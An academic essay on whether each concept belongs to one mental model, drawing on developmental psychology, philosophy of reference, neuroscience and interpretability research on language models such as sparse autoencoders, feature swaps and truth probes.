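The cardinal principle is that the last word in a count tells you how many things there are. A one-knower may count six ducks perfectly, touching each in turn, and then grab a random handful when the experimenter asks for six. Carey thinks that children learn the principle by noticing that the next word in the list goes with one more object. (This may take longer than the table suggests. In 2012, Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner reported that many children who pass the task still don't know which number word applies after someone adds one thing to a set.)

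Before they understand the principle, children can predict that "seven" will follow "six", but not how many ducks there will be when another one joins six. In effect, they have a good model of a list of words but no model of the numbers the words stand for.

It isn't clear how much "six" means to children at this stage. Barbara Sarnecka and Susan Gelman reported in 2004 that children who couldn't yet give six toys knew that "six" stops applying to a set when someone adds or removes an item, but still applies after someone shakes the box holding the set. But in 2008 Kirsten Condry and Elizabeth Spelke found that three-year-olds who could recite the counting list failed to judge that "eight" stops applying when someone doubles a set of eight. If Sarnecka and Gelman are right, these children already take "six" to stand for a particular number, without knowing which.

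### A note on the fridge

Rosa finds a note from Ivan on the fridge that says "Don't forget Balfour." She has never heard of Balfour, who might be a person, a dog, a street or a meeting. But she can wonder whether Balfour is coming to dinner, or hope that Balfour isn't expensive. Her concept BALFOUR combines freely with her other concepts, though she has almost no structure to put it in and can't predict anything about Balfour.

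Labels as bare as this are rare. If Rosa feels an unfamiliar object at the bottom of her bag, she can tell its size and shape by touch, and she already knows how solid objects behave. People usually learn some information along with a new word, too. Putnam suggests that a speaker might know nothing about molybdenum except that it is a metal, but this puts MOLYBDENUM in a model of metals, so the speaker can guess that molybdenum conducts electricity.

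Even when people know something about a name's bearer, what the name refers to may not depend on that knowledge. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that proper names work like mere tags. In his best-known example, which the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* summarises, the only thing many people know about Kurt Gödel is that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man called Schmitt really discovered it, and that Gödel killed him and published the work as his own. People who say that Gödel discovered incompleteness would then be saying something false about Gödel, whereas if "Gödel" meant "whoever discovered incompleteness", they would be saying something true about Schmitt.

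### Concepts as atoms

Conceptual atomists such as Jerry Fodor and Eric Margolis extend this thought from names to most ordinary concepts:

1. People can think about something while knowing very little about it and being wrong about much of the rest.
2. So there is no particular information that someone must have in order to have a concept of it.
3. What makes a concept a concept of cows, then, is a reliable connection between the concept and cows.
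4. So the concept doesn't owe its identity to a place in any model.

The third step needs care because things other than cows can reliably cause a thought of a cow. Laurence and Margolis give the example of a horse in a field on a dark, foggy night. If horses in fog regularly make people think COW, why doesn't COW mean "cow or horse in fog"? Fodor answers that horses in fog trigger COW only because cows do, but cows would still trigger it even if nobody ever mistook a horse for one.

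The main difficulty for atomism is explaining what maintains the connection between a concept and the things it represents. People think COW when there are cows around because they know what cows look like, where they live and what noise they make. Laurence and Margolis call whatever maintains this connection a sustaining mechanism. For a natural kind, the mechanism typically consists of mostly perceptual information about the kind's members and a disposition to count something as a member only if it shares the hidden property that causes the visible ones.

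Sustaining mechanisms also help atomists explain how people can learn concepts that have no parts. Fodor once argued that people can learn a concept only by assembling it from simpler ones, so concepts without parts, apparently including CARBURETOR, must be innate. Laurence and Margolis reply that a person can acquire such a concept by acquiring a mechanism that connects it to carburetors. But such a mechanism often looks very much like a mental model.

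Atomists can fairly reply that the model only supports the concept and isn't part of it, because a different model could have supported it just as well. But this shows only that COW doesn't need any particular model, and it may still need some model.

BALFOUR is awkward for atomists too. If Balfour walked into the kitchen, Rosa wouldn't think BALFOUR, so there is no reliable connection of the kind that Fodor requires. Her concept is more plausibly about Balfour because of its history, which goes back through Ivan's note to whatever he had in mind when he wrote it.

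### Three ways to defend residentialism

A residentialist could deny that these are concepts yet. This reply is most convincing for the placeholders. A one-knower's "six" may be only a word with a place in a rhyme, and if so, the child acquires SIX at about the time she acquires a model of number. The reply is weaker if she already takes the word to stand for a particular number. It fails for BALFOUR, unless having a concept of something takes more than being able to wonder, hope and worry about it. It clearly fails for NOT, which can combine with any thought.

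It is also implausible that the patient lacks the concept ARTHRITIS, because then he has never had a thought about arthritis, including the true ones about his wrists. A residentialist might say instead that he has a private concept that also covers the ailment in his thigh. But then his original belief was true, and he should have told the doctor they were talking about different things. In fact he accepted the correction.

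A second defence is that these concepts belong to very thin models. MOLYBDENUM belongs to a model of metals, even if the speaker's model contains little. But the speaker may also have heard of niobium, and know only that the two are different metals. We can write out this model using the method that Ramsey and Lewis used to define several terms together: "there are two different things, x and y, such that x is a metal and y is a metal." Swapping x and y changes nothing, so the description doesn't determine which of them is molybdenum. The thin model therefore includes MOLYBDENUM but doesn't distinguish it from NIOBIUM.

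The residentialist could add that people call x "molybdenum" and y "niobium". The two roles would then differ, but only in those words. A Spanish speaker who knows equally little about molybdenum would therefore have a different concept of it, because the Spanish word is "molibdeno".

The third defence is that people borrow concepts from other people's models. This works well for ELM and ARTHRITIS, and it explains why the patient listens to his doctor. But it doesn't settle which expert's model ELM belongs to. A forester, a furniture maker and a specialist in Dutch elm disease know different things about elms and probably have different models of them. Either ELM belongs to all three models, which makes it a shared concept, or it belongs to only one, and there should be a reason why, say, the forester's model counts and the furniture maker's doesn't.

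Someone who lacks a model for a concept can't always rely on another person's. People don't consult a logician to find out what they have denied. Or suppose Rosa asks Ivan who Balfour is, and he can't remember writing the note that mentions Balfour. Both can still wonder what Balfour was, and the question has an answer, but nobody now has a model they can rely on.

### How small can a model be?

The residentialist might insist that even BALFOUR has a model, consisting of nothing but BALFOUR. But then the claim that every concept has a model is trivial, because any concept can be its own model. The claim that no concept belongs to more than one model would also be hard to maintain, since BISHOP would belong both to its own model and to the model of chess. If a single label isn't a model, BALFOUR has no model and remains a counterexample to the claim that every concept has one.

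A useful definition of a model has to exclude a lone label but include sparse knowledge, such as Putnam's knowledge of elms. One definition that does this requires a model to contain at least two representations of different things or properties, related so that the thinker can use them to work out something new about their subject. Weiskopf's causal model of cats, in which feeding leads to purring, easily meets this condition, because someone who has the model can predict that a cat will purr after being fed.

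ELM passes this test because it belongs to a model of trees, and ARTHRITIS passes easily. The child's SIX passes once she can use the list to work out how many ducks there will be when another arrives. BALFOUR fails until Ivan remembers that Balfour is his sister's dog, who is coming to stay. Rosa can then predict that Balfour will need walks and will be interested in the sausages. NOT and OR fail because their rules produce a conclusion about a subject only when other concepts supply that subject.

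So this definition avoids triviality and handles the cases that depend on sparse knowledge, but BALFOUR and NOT are still counterexamples to residentialism as a claim about every concept. To avoid them, the residentialist has to restrict the claim to concepts of a subject that the thinker can already reason about. The restricted claim is still substantial, but it covers both ELM and BEECH, so the residentialist would still have to explain how Putnam can have two concepts with the same role in the same model.

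## What experiments on people and brains show

To test residentialism on topics that people can already reason about, researchers need people who have two mental models of the same thing. Electricity is a good topic for this because nobody can see what happens inside a wire, and people often understand electricity by comparing it with something they can see.

### Water and crowds

Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, studied whether people reason with analogies for electric current or only borrow words from them. Some people think of current as water flowing through pipes, with a battery as a raised tank and a resistor (a component that impedes current) as a narrow stretch of pipe. Others think of it as a crowd moving along corridors, with resistors as gates.

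Suppose a 6-volt battery drives current through a 3-ohm resistor. The current is the voltage divided by the resistance, or 2 amps. We then connect a second 3-ohm resistor in parallel, so the current has a second path. Each resistor still has 6 volts across it and carries 2 amps, so the battery now supplies 4 amps.

Someone using the water model tends to notice that the pipes now contain two obstacles, reason that more obstruction means less flow, and predict less than 2 amps. Someone using the crowd model imagines two gates side by side, concludes that twice as many people can get through each minute, and correctly predicts 4 amps.

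The water model should work better than the crowd model for two batteries in parallel. Two tanks side by side have the same depth of water as one, so the pressure is the same, and someone using this model should correctly conclude that the current stays at 2 amps. A crowd has no obvious counterpart to a battery, so the crowd model gives little help.

In the first experiment, 36 students who knew little physics judged whether the current in such circuits would be greater than, equal to or less than in a simple one. They then reported which picture they had used. The analysis covered only the seven who consistently thought of a fluid and understood how water behaves, and the eight who consistently thought of moving objects. As predicted, the fluid group did better on batteries and the moving-objects group did better on resistors. But the evidence is thin. Gentner and Gentner report the difference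 in pattern as significant at the 5% level, but their F(1,13) of 4.53 is below the cut-off of about 4.67. The students also described their models after answering, so some may have picked the description that suited their answers.

In the second experiment, 18 people each learned one of three models: water with a pump, water with a tank, or a crowd of mice urged on by a loudspeaker. The mouse group correctly avoided saying that parallel resistors reduce the current in 93% of answers, compared with 63% for the two water groups combined. The mouse group also indicated more often that the current rises (71%, compared with 50% for the pump group and 40% for the tank group), but this difference was not statistically significant. The tank model gave no advantage with parallel batteries. Many participants did not understand how tanks combine either, so they had no useful knowledge to apply to batteries.

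Even a much larger study of this kind wouldn't distinguish residentialism from the shared-concept view. A residentialist expects people's errors to depend on which model they use, because a concept confined to the water model supports only that model's inferences. But people would also reach different answers with each model if they had a single CURRENT concept connected to both.

A more informative case is one person in the interviews who began with the water model and predicted less current through parallel resistors. The experimenter suggested thinking of a crowd, and the person soon worked out that two gates would let twice as many people through. The second answer corrected the first, which is easy to explain if the person used one concept of current for both. But the person could also have had two separate concepts and connected them because the experimenter asked about the same circuit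 both times.

Gentner and Gentner's theory of analogy gives the shared-concept view more support than their data do. On this theory, people carry over relations between objects but few of the objects' properties. People who compare electricity to water infer that current increases with voltage, as flow increases with pressure, but they don't infer that electricity is wet. The theory treats the relation as identical in both cases, so the concept INCREASES WITH would occur in both a model of plumbing and a model of circuits. A residentialist would have to say that learners make a second copy of the relation for circuits, and it is hard to see how the copy would differ from the original.

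### Childhood theories in adult minds

People can also have two models of a subject because they learned one as young children and the other at school. Young children often think that coats produce heat, since putting one on makes them warmer. They may keep this idea even after they learn that coats only keep heat in.

In 2012, Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked people to judge statements as true or false as quickly as they could. "Ovens produce heat" is true on both the childhood theory of heat and the scientific one, and "rain produces heat" is false on both. "Coats produce heat" is true only on the childhood theory, and "pressure produces heat" is true only on the scientific one. Scientific American reported that 150 college students judged 200 such statements. The students were slower and less accurate on statements that were true on only one of the theories.

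*Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) gives detailed figures for an earlier group of 65 students. On heat and related topics, the students correctly judged 85% of the statements on which the theories agree and 61% of those on which they conflict, taking an average of 3.59 and 4.15 seconds respectively. In all ten subjects tested, from fractions to astronomy, students were less accurate and slower when the theories conflicted, though the difference in speed was statistically significant in only eight.

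Shtulman and Valcarcel infer that the students had suppressed their childhood theories rather than replaced them. If the new theory had overwritten the old one, nothing would have been left to interfere. Shtulman and Lombrozo defend the same view of conceptual change more generally in *Bundles of Contradiction*. They point out that different theories can fit the same phenomenon, such as the giraffe's long neck.

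The delay is hard to remove. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, found that 100 students took an average of 1.06 seconds to correctly judge statements on which science and intuition conflict, and 0.94 seconds for the others. Seeing scientific diagrams between statements made students more accurate but no faster. In a second study, 138 students took a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter. Their accuracy on conflicting statements about the subject they studied rose from 81% to 92%. They also became faster, but by about as much in the subject they hadn't studied, so practice with the task probably explains the gain in speed. Expertise doesn't remove the delay either, since biology professors are slower to classify plants than animals as living things.

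Patrice Potvin and colleagues objected that people may be slow to judge conflicting statements simply because these are less familiar. Stricker, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *Interference between naïve and scientific theories occurs in mathematics*, tried to avoid this problem by using 196 mathematical statements, which depend less on everyday experience. For example, 1/3 + 1/4 = 2/7 is false but looks right to someone who adds the numerators and the denominators. Their 62 students were less accurate on conflicting statements in all five branches of mathematics, and slower in all but probability.

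This answers part of the objection, but the statements may also differ in difficulty. One conflicting statement was 1/10 + 1/10 = 1/5, and the matching statement without a conflict was 1/4 + 2/4 = 3/4. Only the first requires students to reduce a fraction, from 2/10 to 1/5. Stricker and colleagues also found that students who were better at mathematics lost less accuracy on conflicting statements, while a test of the general ability to suppress irrelevant meanings didn't reliably predict the loss. If adults do suppress their childhood theories, their ability to do so seems to depend mainly on knowing the subject.

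What survives may also be an association rather than a theory. Someone could hesitate over "coats produce heat" because they associate coats with warmth, without having a model that explains or predicts anything. The case for a surviving model rests on how widespread the effect is and how well it matches children's explanations.

If childhood models do survive, residentialists can no longer say that learners replace one group of concepts with another, but they can say that learners add the new concepts and keep the old ones. Shtulman and Young come close to this when they say that learning science means acquiring further representations of a subject rather than refining a single one. They suggest that "clouds have weight" may activate both a scientific and an intuitive sense of weight. On the shared-concept view, a single concept WEIGHT leads to two theories that give different answers.

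The theories could interfere with each other without sharing a concept, because two different concepts can compete for one response. For example, people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" appears in green ink, even though RED and GREEN are different concepts. Similarly, one concept of weight might prompt a student to press "true" while another prompts the student to press "false".

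### Neurons that respond to one person

In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from eight people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The electrodes recorded from neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain that includes the hippocampus. The patients looked at pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. Of 993 units (single neurons or small clusters that the electrodes couldn't separate), 132 responded to at least one picture. Fifty-one of these responded to different pictures of the same person or thing. One unit responded to photographs and a drawing of the actress Halle Berry, to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and to her written name.

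Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. The one for Berry responded in much the same way whether the patient saw her face or read her name. But a face and a name are two ways of reaching what someone knows about Berry, not two models of her. A residentialist could therefore place the concept HALLE BERRY in a model of the film world and expect the same recordings as anyone else.

A concept cell can respond to more than one thing. In later testing, a unit that had responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. In 2015, Matias Ison, Quian Quiroga and Itzhak Fried showed patients composite pictures of people at landmarks, such as Clint Eastwood at the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Some neurons that had responded only to the person began to respond to the landmark as well, sometimes after the patient had seen the composite just once. The patients had learned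 to connect the person with the landmark without mistaking one for the other. So a neuron may respond to two different things because their concepts are linked.

Hernan Rey, Quian Quiroga and colleagues tested whether context changes how neurons respond to a person or place in a study published in 2025. They had reason to expect an effect, because a rat's place cells often change their firing when the rat moves to a different room. The patients learned two stories about the same person or place and later recalled them. Of the neurons that responded to the person or place, 97% showed no detectable difference between the stories during learning, and none showed a detectable difference during recall. Fewer than 1% of the other neurons responded to a person or place in only one of the two stories. Using all the recordings together, the researchers could tell which person or place a story was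 about, but not which of the two stories it was.

Residentialism allows a concept to appear in many temporary models, and following a story takes only a temporary model. This result would therefore be surprising only if the patients had formed a separate concept of the person for each story, which residentialism does not require. A more relevant recording would come from a patient who wires a battery into a lamp and later sorts the battery from the rubbish.

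If the same neuron responded in both tasks, it might be part of a single BATTERY concept or part of a link between two. It might also be a label that helps the brain find memories involving batteries but plays no part in reasoning about batteries. This last possibility is a serious one for neurons in the hippocampus. In 1953, a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could then form hardly any lasting new memories of events, but he could still hold a conversation and do crosswords. People evidently don't need an intact hippocampus to use concepts they already have.

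### A duck with four legs

Semantic dementia has almost the opposite effect. People with this disease, which damages the front parts of the temporal lobes, often remember recent events fairly well but gradually lose their knowledge of what things are. Elizabeth Warrington described three such patients in 1975. A patient may be unable to name a duck, pick one out when someone else names it, or match its picture to a quack. When Sasha Bozeat and colleagues asked patients to look at a drawing of an animal and then draw it from memory, some gave a duck four legs.

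The same knowledge seems to be missing whichever task the patient attempts. Karalyn Patterson, Peter Nestor and Timothy Rogers explained this in 2007 with the hub-and-spoke account. The spokes are brain areas that specialise in shape, colour, sound, movement and words. The hub, in the anterior temporal lobes, connects the spokes and represents similarities that none of them captures alone. A pear is shaped like a light bulb, for example, but has more in common with a banana. Damage to one spoke should therefore affect one kind of information, while damage to the hub should affect nearly everything a person knows about an animal such as a duck.

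Gorana Pobric, Elizabeth Jefferies and Matthew Lambon Ralph tested this prediction in 2010 by briefly disrupting small areas of healthy volunteers' brains with magnetic pulses. Disrupting the anterior temporal lobe made the volunteers slower to name all kinds of things. Disrupting a parietal area involved in handling objects slowed them only when they named things that people handle, such as tools.

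Other researchers think that knowledge of ducks is distributed among the specialised areas and their connections, with no general hub. Khalidi describes evidence that meaning involves such areas. When people in a scanner read "lick", "pick" and "kick", activity increased in or next to the areas that move the tongue, fingers and feet. Semantic dementia also damages tissue beyond the anterior temporal lobes, so it might disrupt many connections rather than one hub. And when surgeons remove one anterior temporal lobe to treat epilepsy, the loss of knowledge is usually much milder than in semantic dementia. Supporters of the hub reply that the remaining lobe compensates, which is reasonable, since the disease usually affects both.

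An area that binds information together would also have to do more than register that several features occur together. Khalidi points out that representing an apple as red and round is simpler than representing that if it is red, it is probably ripe. The second thought requires a logical relation as well as a list of features, and it is not obvious that either a single hub or many local hubs would supply that relation.

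A hub fits the shared-concept view well. If models of many different subjects all use one representation of ducks, damaging it should affect all of them. But naming a duck, drawing it and recognising its quack are different tasks that could all depend on one model of animals. Patients usually lose knowledge of tools and foods as well, but a residentialist can say that the disease damages many models at once, even if those models share no representations.

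Knowledge of numbers sometimes survives semantic dementia. In 2001, Marinella Cappelletti, Brian Butterworth and Michael Kopelman described a man with the condition who had lost much of his knowledge of words and objects but could still calculate. This suggests that a mental model of number can work without most other models. The case doesn't show whether he uses the same concept SIX to add six and three and to count out six coins to pay for a newspaper.

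### Teaching a fact through one model and testing it in another

A better experiment would check whether people can use something they have just learned through one model while reasoning with another. It could use Gentner and Gentner's circuits. Beginners would learn the water model for problems about batteries and the crowd model for problems about resistors. The water lessons would call the current "flow" and the crowd lessons would call it "traffic", so that a shared word couldn't connect them. There would be three groups:

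- People in the first group learn from the start that flow and traffic are one quantity.
- Those in the second learn about flow and traffic as if they were two quantities, and find out only at the end that they are the same.
- The third group gets both lessons without any comment on how flow and traffic are related.

The experimenters would first check that people had two models. A person would pass if, when thinking of electricity as water, they said that parallel resistors reduce the current, but when thinking of it as a crowd, they said that the resistors increase it. This check doesn't depend on which concepts the models contain, so a residentialist couldn't explain away the results by counting the two models as one afterwards.

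During a later water lesson, everyone learns that a flow of more than 3 blows the fuse. They then see the circuit with two parallel resistors and have to say whether its fuse will blow. They can use the crowd model to work out that the traffic is 4, but they learned the limit only in the water lesson. They can't work out the limit by analogy, because nothing about crowds suggests it should be 3 rather than 5. As in Shtulman and Young's tutorial study, the experimenters would also test a fact they hadn't taught, to separate learning from practice.

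Before answering, everyone is reminded about the fuse, so that forgetting it isn't mistaken for failing to make the connection. Half of each group is also reminded that flow and traffic are the same. If the second group has two linked concepts, this extra reminder should help at least some of its members, which would show that the test can detect such links.

The first group provides the main test. Residentialism implies that people in this group have two concepts because they have two models, so the extra reminder should help them too, or at least make them faster. On the shared-concept view, the reminder should make no difference once they remember the limit. A perfect link would also lead us to expect no difference, but it is hardly a rival to a shared concept. The third group would show what beginners do when nobody tells them how the two pictures are related, which is how many people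 first encounter them.

The experiment would need far more people than Gentner and Gentner had. If the extra reminder raised the proportion of correct answers from 60% to 85%, about 50 people in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that the reminder has almost no effect would take about 220 people in each condition, enough to rule out a difference of ten percentage points if about 85% answer correctly either way.

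## Whether a neural network has one representation per concept

Psychologists have to infer from people's answers whether flow and traffic are one concept or two. Researchers can record everything that happens inside an artificial neural network, change any part and run it again. This should make representations easier to count, but the count depends on the tools, which sometimes produce duplicates that are not in the network.

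### Reading and changing a network

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for it, called activations. We can think of this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a pattern across many numbers, and some directions correspond to something recognisable, such as the language of the text.

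Researchers train a linear probe to find a direction for a concept they have chosen in advance. For truth, they collect the activations h₁, h₂, ... for many true and false statements, then look for weights that make the score w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... high for the true ones and low for the false ones. If the scores also separate new statements, the activations carry information about truth, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers strengthen, remove or swap a direction and see whether the output changes.

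In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) says that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies and changing it alters the concept's role in the network's predictions. He argues that single neurons rarely meet both conditions, but this leaves open whether directions in activation space do. He uses "represents" in the same sense as when we say that the letter m represents mass in Newton's equations. A network could therefore represent batteries in this sense without having a concept BATTERY that it can recombine with other concepts.

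A sparse autoencoder finds directions without a researcher choosing them first. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations, x, from a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, ...:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ...

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version, b is a constant, and each f is the strength of one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

where the first term is the error and S(f) is a penalty that grows as more features become active. The number λ sets how much the penalty matters. The result is a dictionary in which only a few features are active at a time.

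Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, which is a hypothesis about what the feature represents. A feature that someone labels "battery" after reading about phones may not activate for car batteries, or may also activate for chargers. Calling it "the battery feature" also implies that there is only one.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

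*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces which features affect which others on a given prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024. It uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder with 30 million features. Three of the prompts ask for the opposite of "small", in English, French and Chinese.

The network seems to find the opposite of "small" in much the same way in each language. Some features represent smallness, regardless of language, and others represent the request for an opposite. Together they activate features for largeness. A separate group of features detects the language of the prompt, partly from its quotation marks, and helps select the word for "large" in that language.

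Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing one part at a time. They replaced the features for opposites with synonym features taken from an English prompt, and the network gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. When they replaced the smallness features with heat features, also from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Changing the language features changed only the language of the answer. The answer changed to a synonym only when the synonym features were about four times as active as in the original prompt, which is a reason for some caution, though the threshold was similar in each language.

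The sharing is also incomplete. Of 27 features in the multilingual part of the circuit, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three. In a broader test with translated paragraphs, the overlap between languages was greatest in the middle layers, and features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language.

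These results are evidence against the network having a separate representation of smallness for each word, but not against residentialism, because English, French and Chinese are not three subjects. A residentialist could place SMALL in a single model of size that a speaker can reach from any language, much as a neuron that responds to both Halle Berry's face and her name might belong to one model of the film world.

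### An addition table in a list of references

Another finding comes closer to reuse across subjects. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in texts without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it responded just before the minute an observation ended. The observation had started at minute 6 and similar ones had lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45.

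The addition feature was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume came out in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the network predicted 1998 instead, so the feature was helping to produce the date. Anyone who had seen it only in sums might have labelled it "arithmetic exercises" and underestimated how widely the network uses it.

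A residentialist could reply that the feature belongs to a model of arithmetic, which the network uses whenever it computes a sum. This is plausible, but it makes the case less useful for deciding between the two views. Like OR, adding 6 and 9 applies to any subject, so we would expect a network to reuse it even if most concepts specific to a subject each stayed in one model.

Such examples also do not show how common reuse is, because Lindsey and colleagues mostly describe their successes. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

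### Replacing France with China

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested reuse with subject concepts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word they studied, they found the direction that makes a network more likely to produce it, immediately or later in the text. To find it, they averaged over a thousand prompts how small changes in the activations at one layer affect the activations at the last. The average reflects the network's general tendency to produce the word, rather than an effect specific to one prompt.

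They then swapped pairs of words inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 by measuring how strongly the activations pointed in each word's direction and exchanging the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. Given a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the network normally answers 8. After they swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6, although neither word was in the prompt.

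The most relevant experiment replaced a representation of "France" inside the network with one of "China", and used the same swap for several questions. When prompted for France's capital, language and continent, the network gave China's. If the network had a separate representation of France for each question, a single swap would be unlikely to change all the answers correctly.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words. They asked four kinds of question about each category and tried 12 swaps per question, for 192 trials in all. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred where the original word's direction was only weakly active, so the network may have represented the numbers in a way the word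 directions don't capture. These trials show that the network can use one representation to answer several questions, but they leave about half the cases unexplained.

Another experiment found a limit to this sharing. The researchers gave the network passages in Spanish and swapped its representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, it answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The network must have had another representation of the language that guided its writing.

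The network can also represent the length of a line in two ways, one for routine writing and one for answering questions. When it continues a passage with regular line breaks, it breaks its lines at about the right place, but no direction for a number word becomes active, and swapping such directions doesn't change where the line breaks. When someone asks how long the line is, these directions do become active, and swapping them changes the answer.

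Word directions can account for a median of only 6–7% of the variation in the activations that the researchers used to represent a whole concept. But when the network had to name something it was representing internally, swapping the part that word directions account for brought the new word into its top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the researchers swapped the rest.

The word directions resemble the interface that Shea describes, because many processes can use the information they carry. But Gurnee and colleagues don't show that the other processes are self-contained, as Shea's special-purpose systems are. Their method also produces an unordered list of single words, so it could reveal MAN, BITES and DOG without revealing who bit whom.

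Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found another case in which a network separates representations by use. When a text describes several people or things in turn, the activations for a single token can carry information about both the current one and the previous one. The two sets of information lie in largely separate directions and serve different purposes. If a text says that Anna's coat is red and then turns to Ben, a probe that finds the colour of the current person's coat may miss the colour of Anna's, even though the network still represents it in other directions.

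None of these divisions is between subject matters. A single swap changed the network's answers about both authors and money, whereas residentialism predicts that a model of literature and a model of currencies will represent Spanish differently. The swap didn't affect another way of using the same information. This division is more like Piccinini's distinction between implicit and explicit concepts than like a division between models, though it would be rash to equate it with Piccinini's.

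### Three blues that may be one

Researchers sometimes find several representations of one concept because of the tools they use. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and would use two of them, BLUE and SQUARE, to reconstruct the activations for a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine features, one for each combination, and would need only BLUE SQUARE.

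Training penalises active features, so it favours the larger dictionary. If the penalty is λ for each active feature, the total for a blue square is 2λ with six features and λ with nine, even though both dictionaries reconstruct it equally well. A researcher using the larger dictionary would find blue in three places and might conclude that the network has a separate concept of blue for each shape, when the network could have a single direction for blue.

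Feature splitting occurs when one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In an early example, a feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) split into three, including one for letters and one for digits. To see what larger dictionaries add, Leask and colleagues moved features from them into smaller ones for the same network. Some features reduced the error, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. For example, the smallest dictionary for the language model GPT-2 had no feature for the phrase "make sure". Other features increased the error, because the smaller dictionary already contained the same information in another form.

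They then trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 features, to see whether these had simpler parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. When another language model had to match such breakdowns to the original features, it picked the right one out of five 73% of the time, where guessing would get 20%. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the original directions. So this is good evidence that features are often composite, but much weaker evidence that the parts are the real units.

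A dictionary can also make a shared representation look as if it has exceptions. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described a feature that responded to words beginning with S, except certain ones such as "short". The dictionary had a separate feature for "short" whose direction already included the first-letter information, so leaving the general feature off meant one fewer active feature. They called this absorption. Someone who monitored only the general feature might think that the network didn't represent the first letter of "short".

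Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of a network's basic features, and suggest choosing a size to suit the task. The advice is reasonable for practical work, but the conclusion means that we can't count concepts by counting features. Splitting makes one representation look like several, and a coarse feature could hide a difference that the network uses.

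### Copies in the network itself

Sometimes a concept appears to have several representations because of how the network is organised, not because of the tools used to study it. Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2025) compared small networks that drew practically identical pictures, such as a skull, and found that they were organised differently inside. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the others to reproduce those pictures using gradient descent, the usual method. In the Picbreeder network that drew the skull, changing a single connection could make a sensible change, such as opening the mouth. Similar changes to the trained network mostly distorted the picture.

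Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured because the network handles some things, such as the symmetry of the face, in several disconnected places when it could have used one. They also call it entangled because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent of it. The researchers could inspect every neuron directly, so a sparse autoencoder can't have created the copies.

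This shows that training can leave a network with several representations of one thing, even if they can't be detected from its output. It doesn't show that this is true of large language models, though Kumar and colleagues suspect it may be. A network that draws only one skull gains little from representing symmetry once, but a language model gains more from reusing what it learns about addition, because addition appears in thousands of different texts.

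### A probe for truth

Several groups have tested whether a probe trained on true and false statements about one topic, such as cities, also distinguishes true from false statements about another, such as chemistry. They usually report AUROC rather than accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one has an AUROC of 0.

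Probes trained on one kind of truth sometimes work very well on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes for five types of truth all scored above 0.95 on their own type and worked well on the other four. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on exam questions than probes trained on the exam questions themselves. This would be surprising if the network represented truth very differently in the two cases.

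A probe can transfer perfectly between subjects without detecting the intended concept. *Rift* (2026) trained separate probes on geography, science and history to distinguish lies from honest answers, then tested each probe on the other two subjects. All six tests gave a perfect score of 1.000. But the lies in every subject followed the same template, and the paper warns that the probes may have learned to recognise the template.

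A probe's failure is just as hard to interpret. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) took probes trained on plain statements and tested them on statements containing "not". The probes worked in the middle layers, but in layers 4 to 10 they scored close to 0, systematically labeling true statements false and false statements true.

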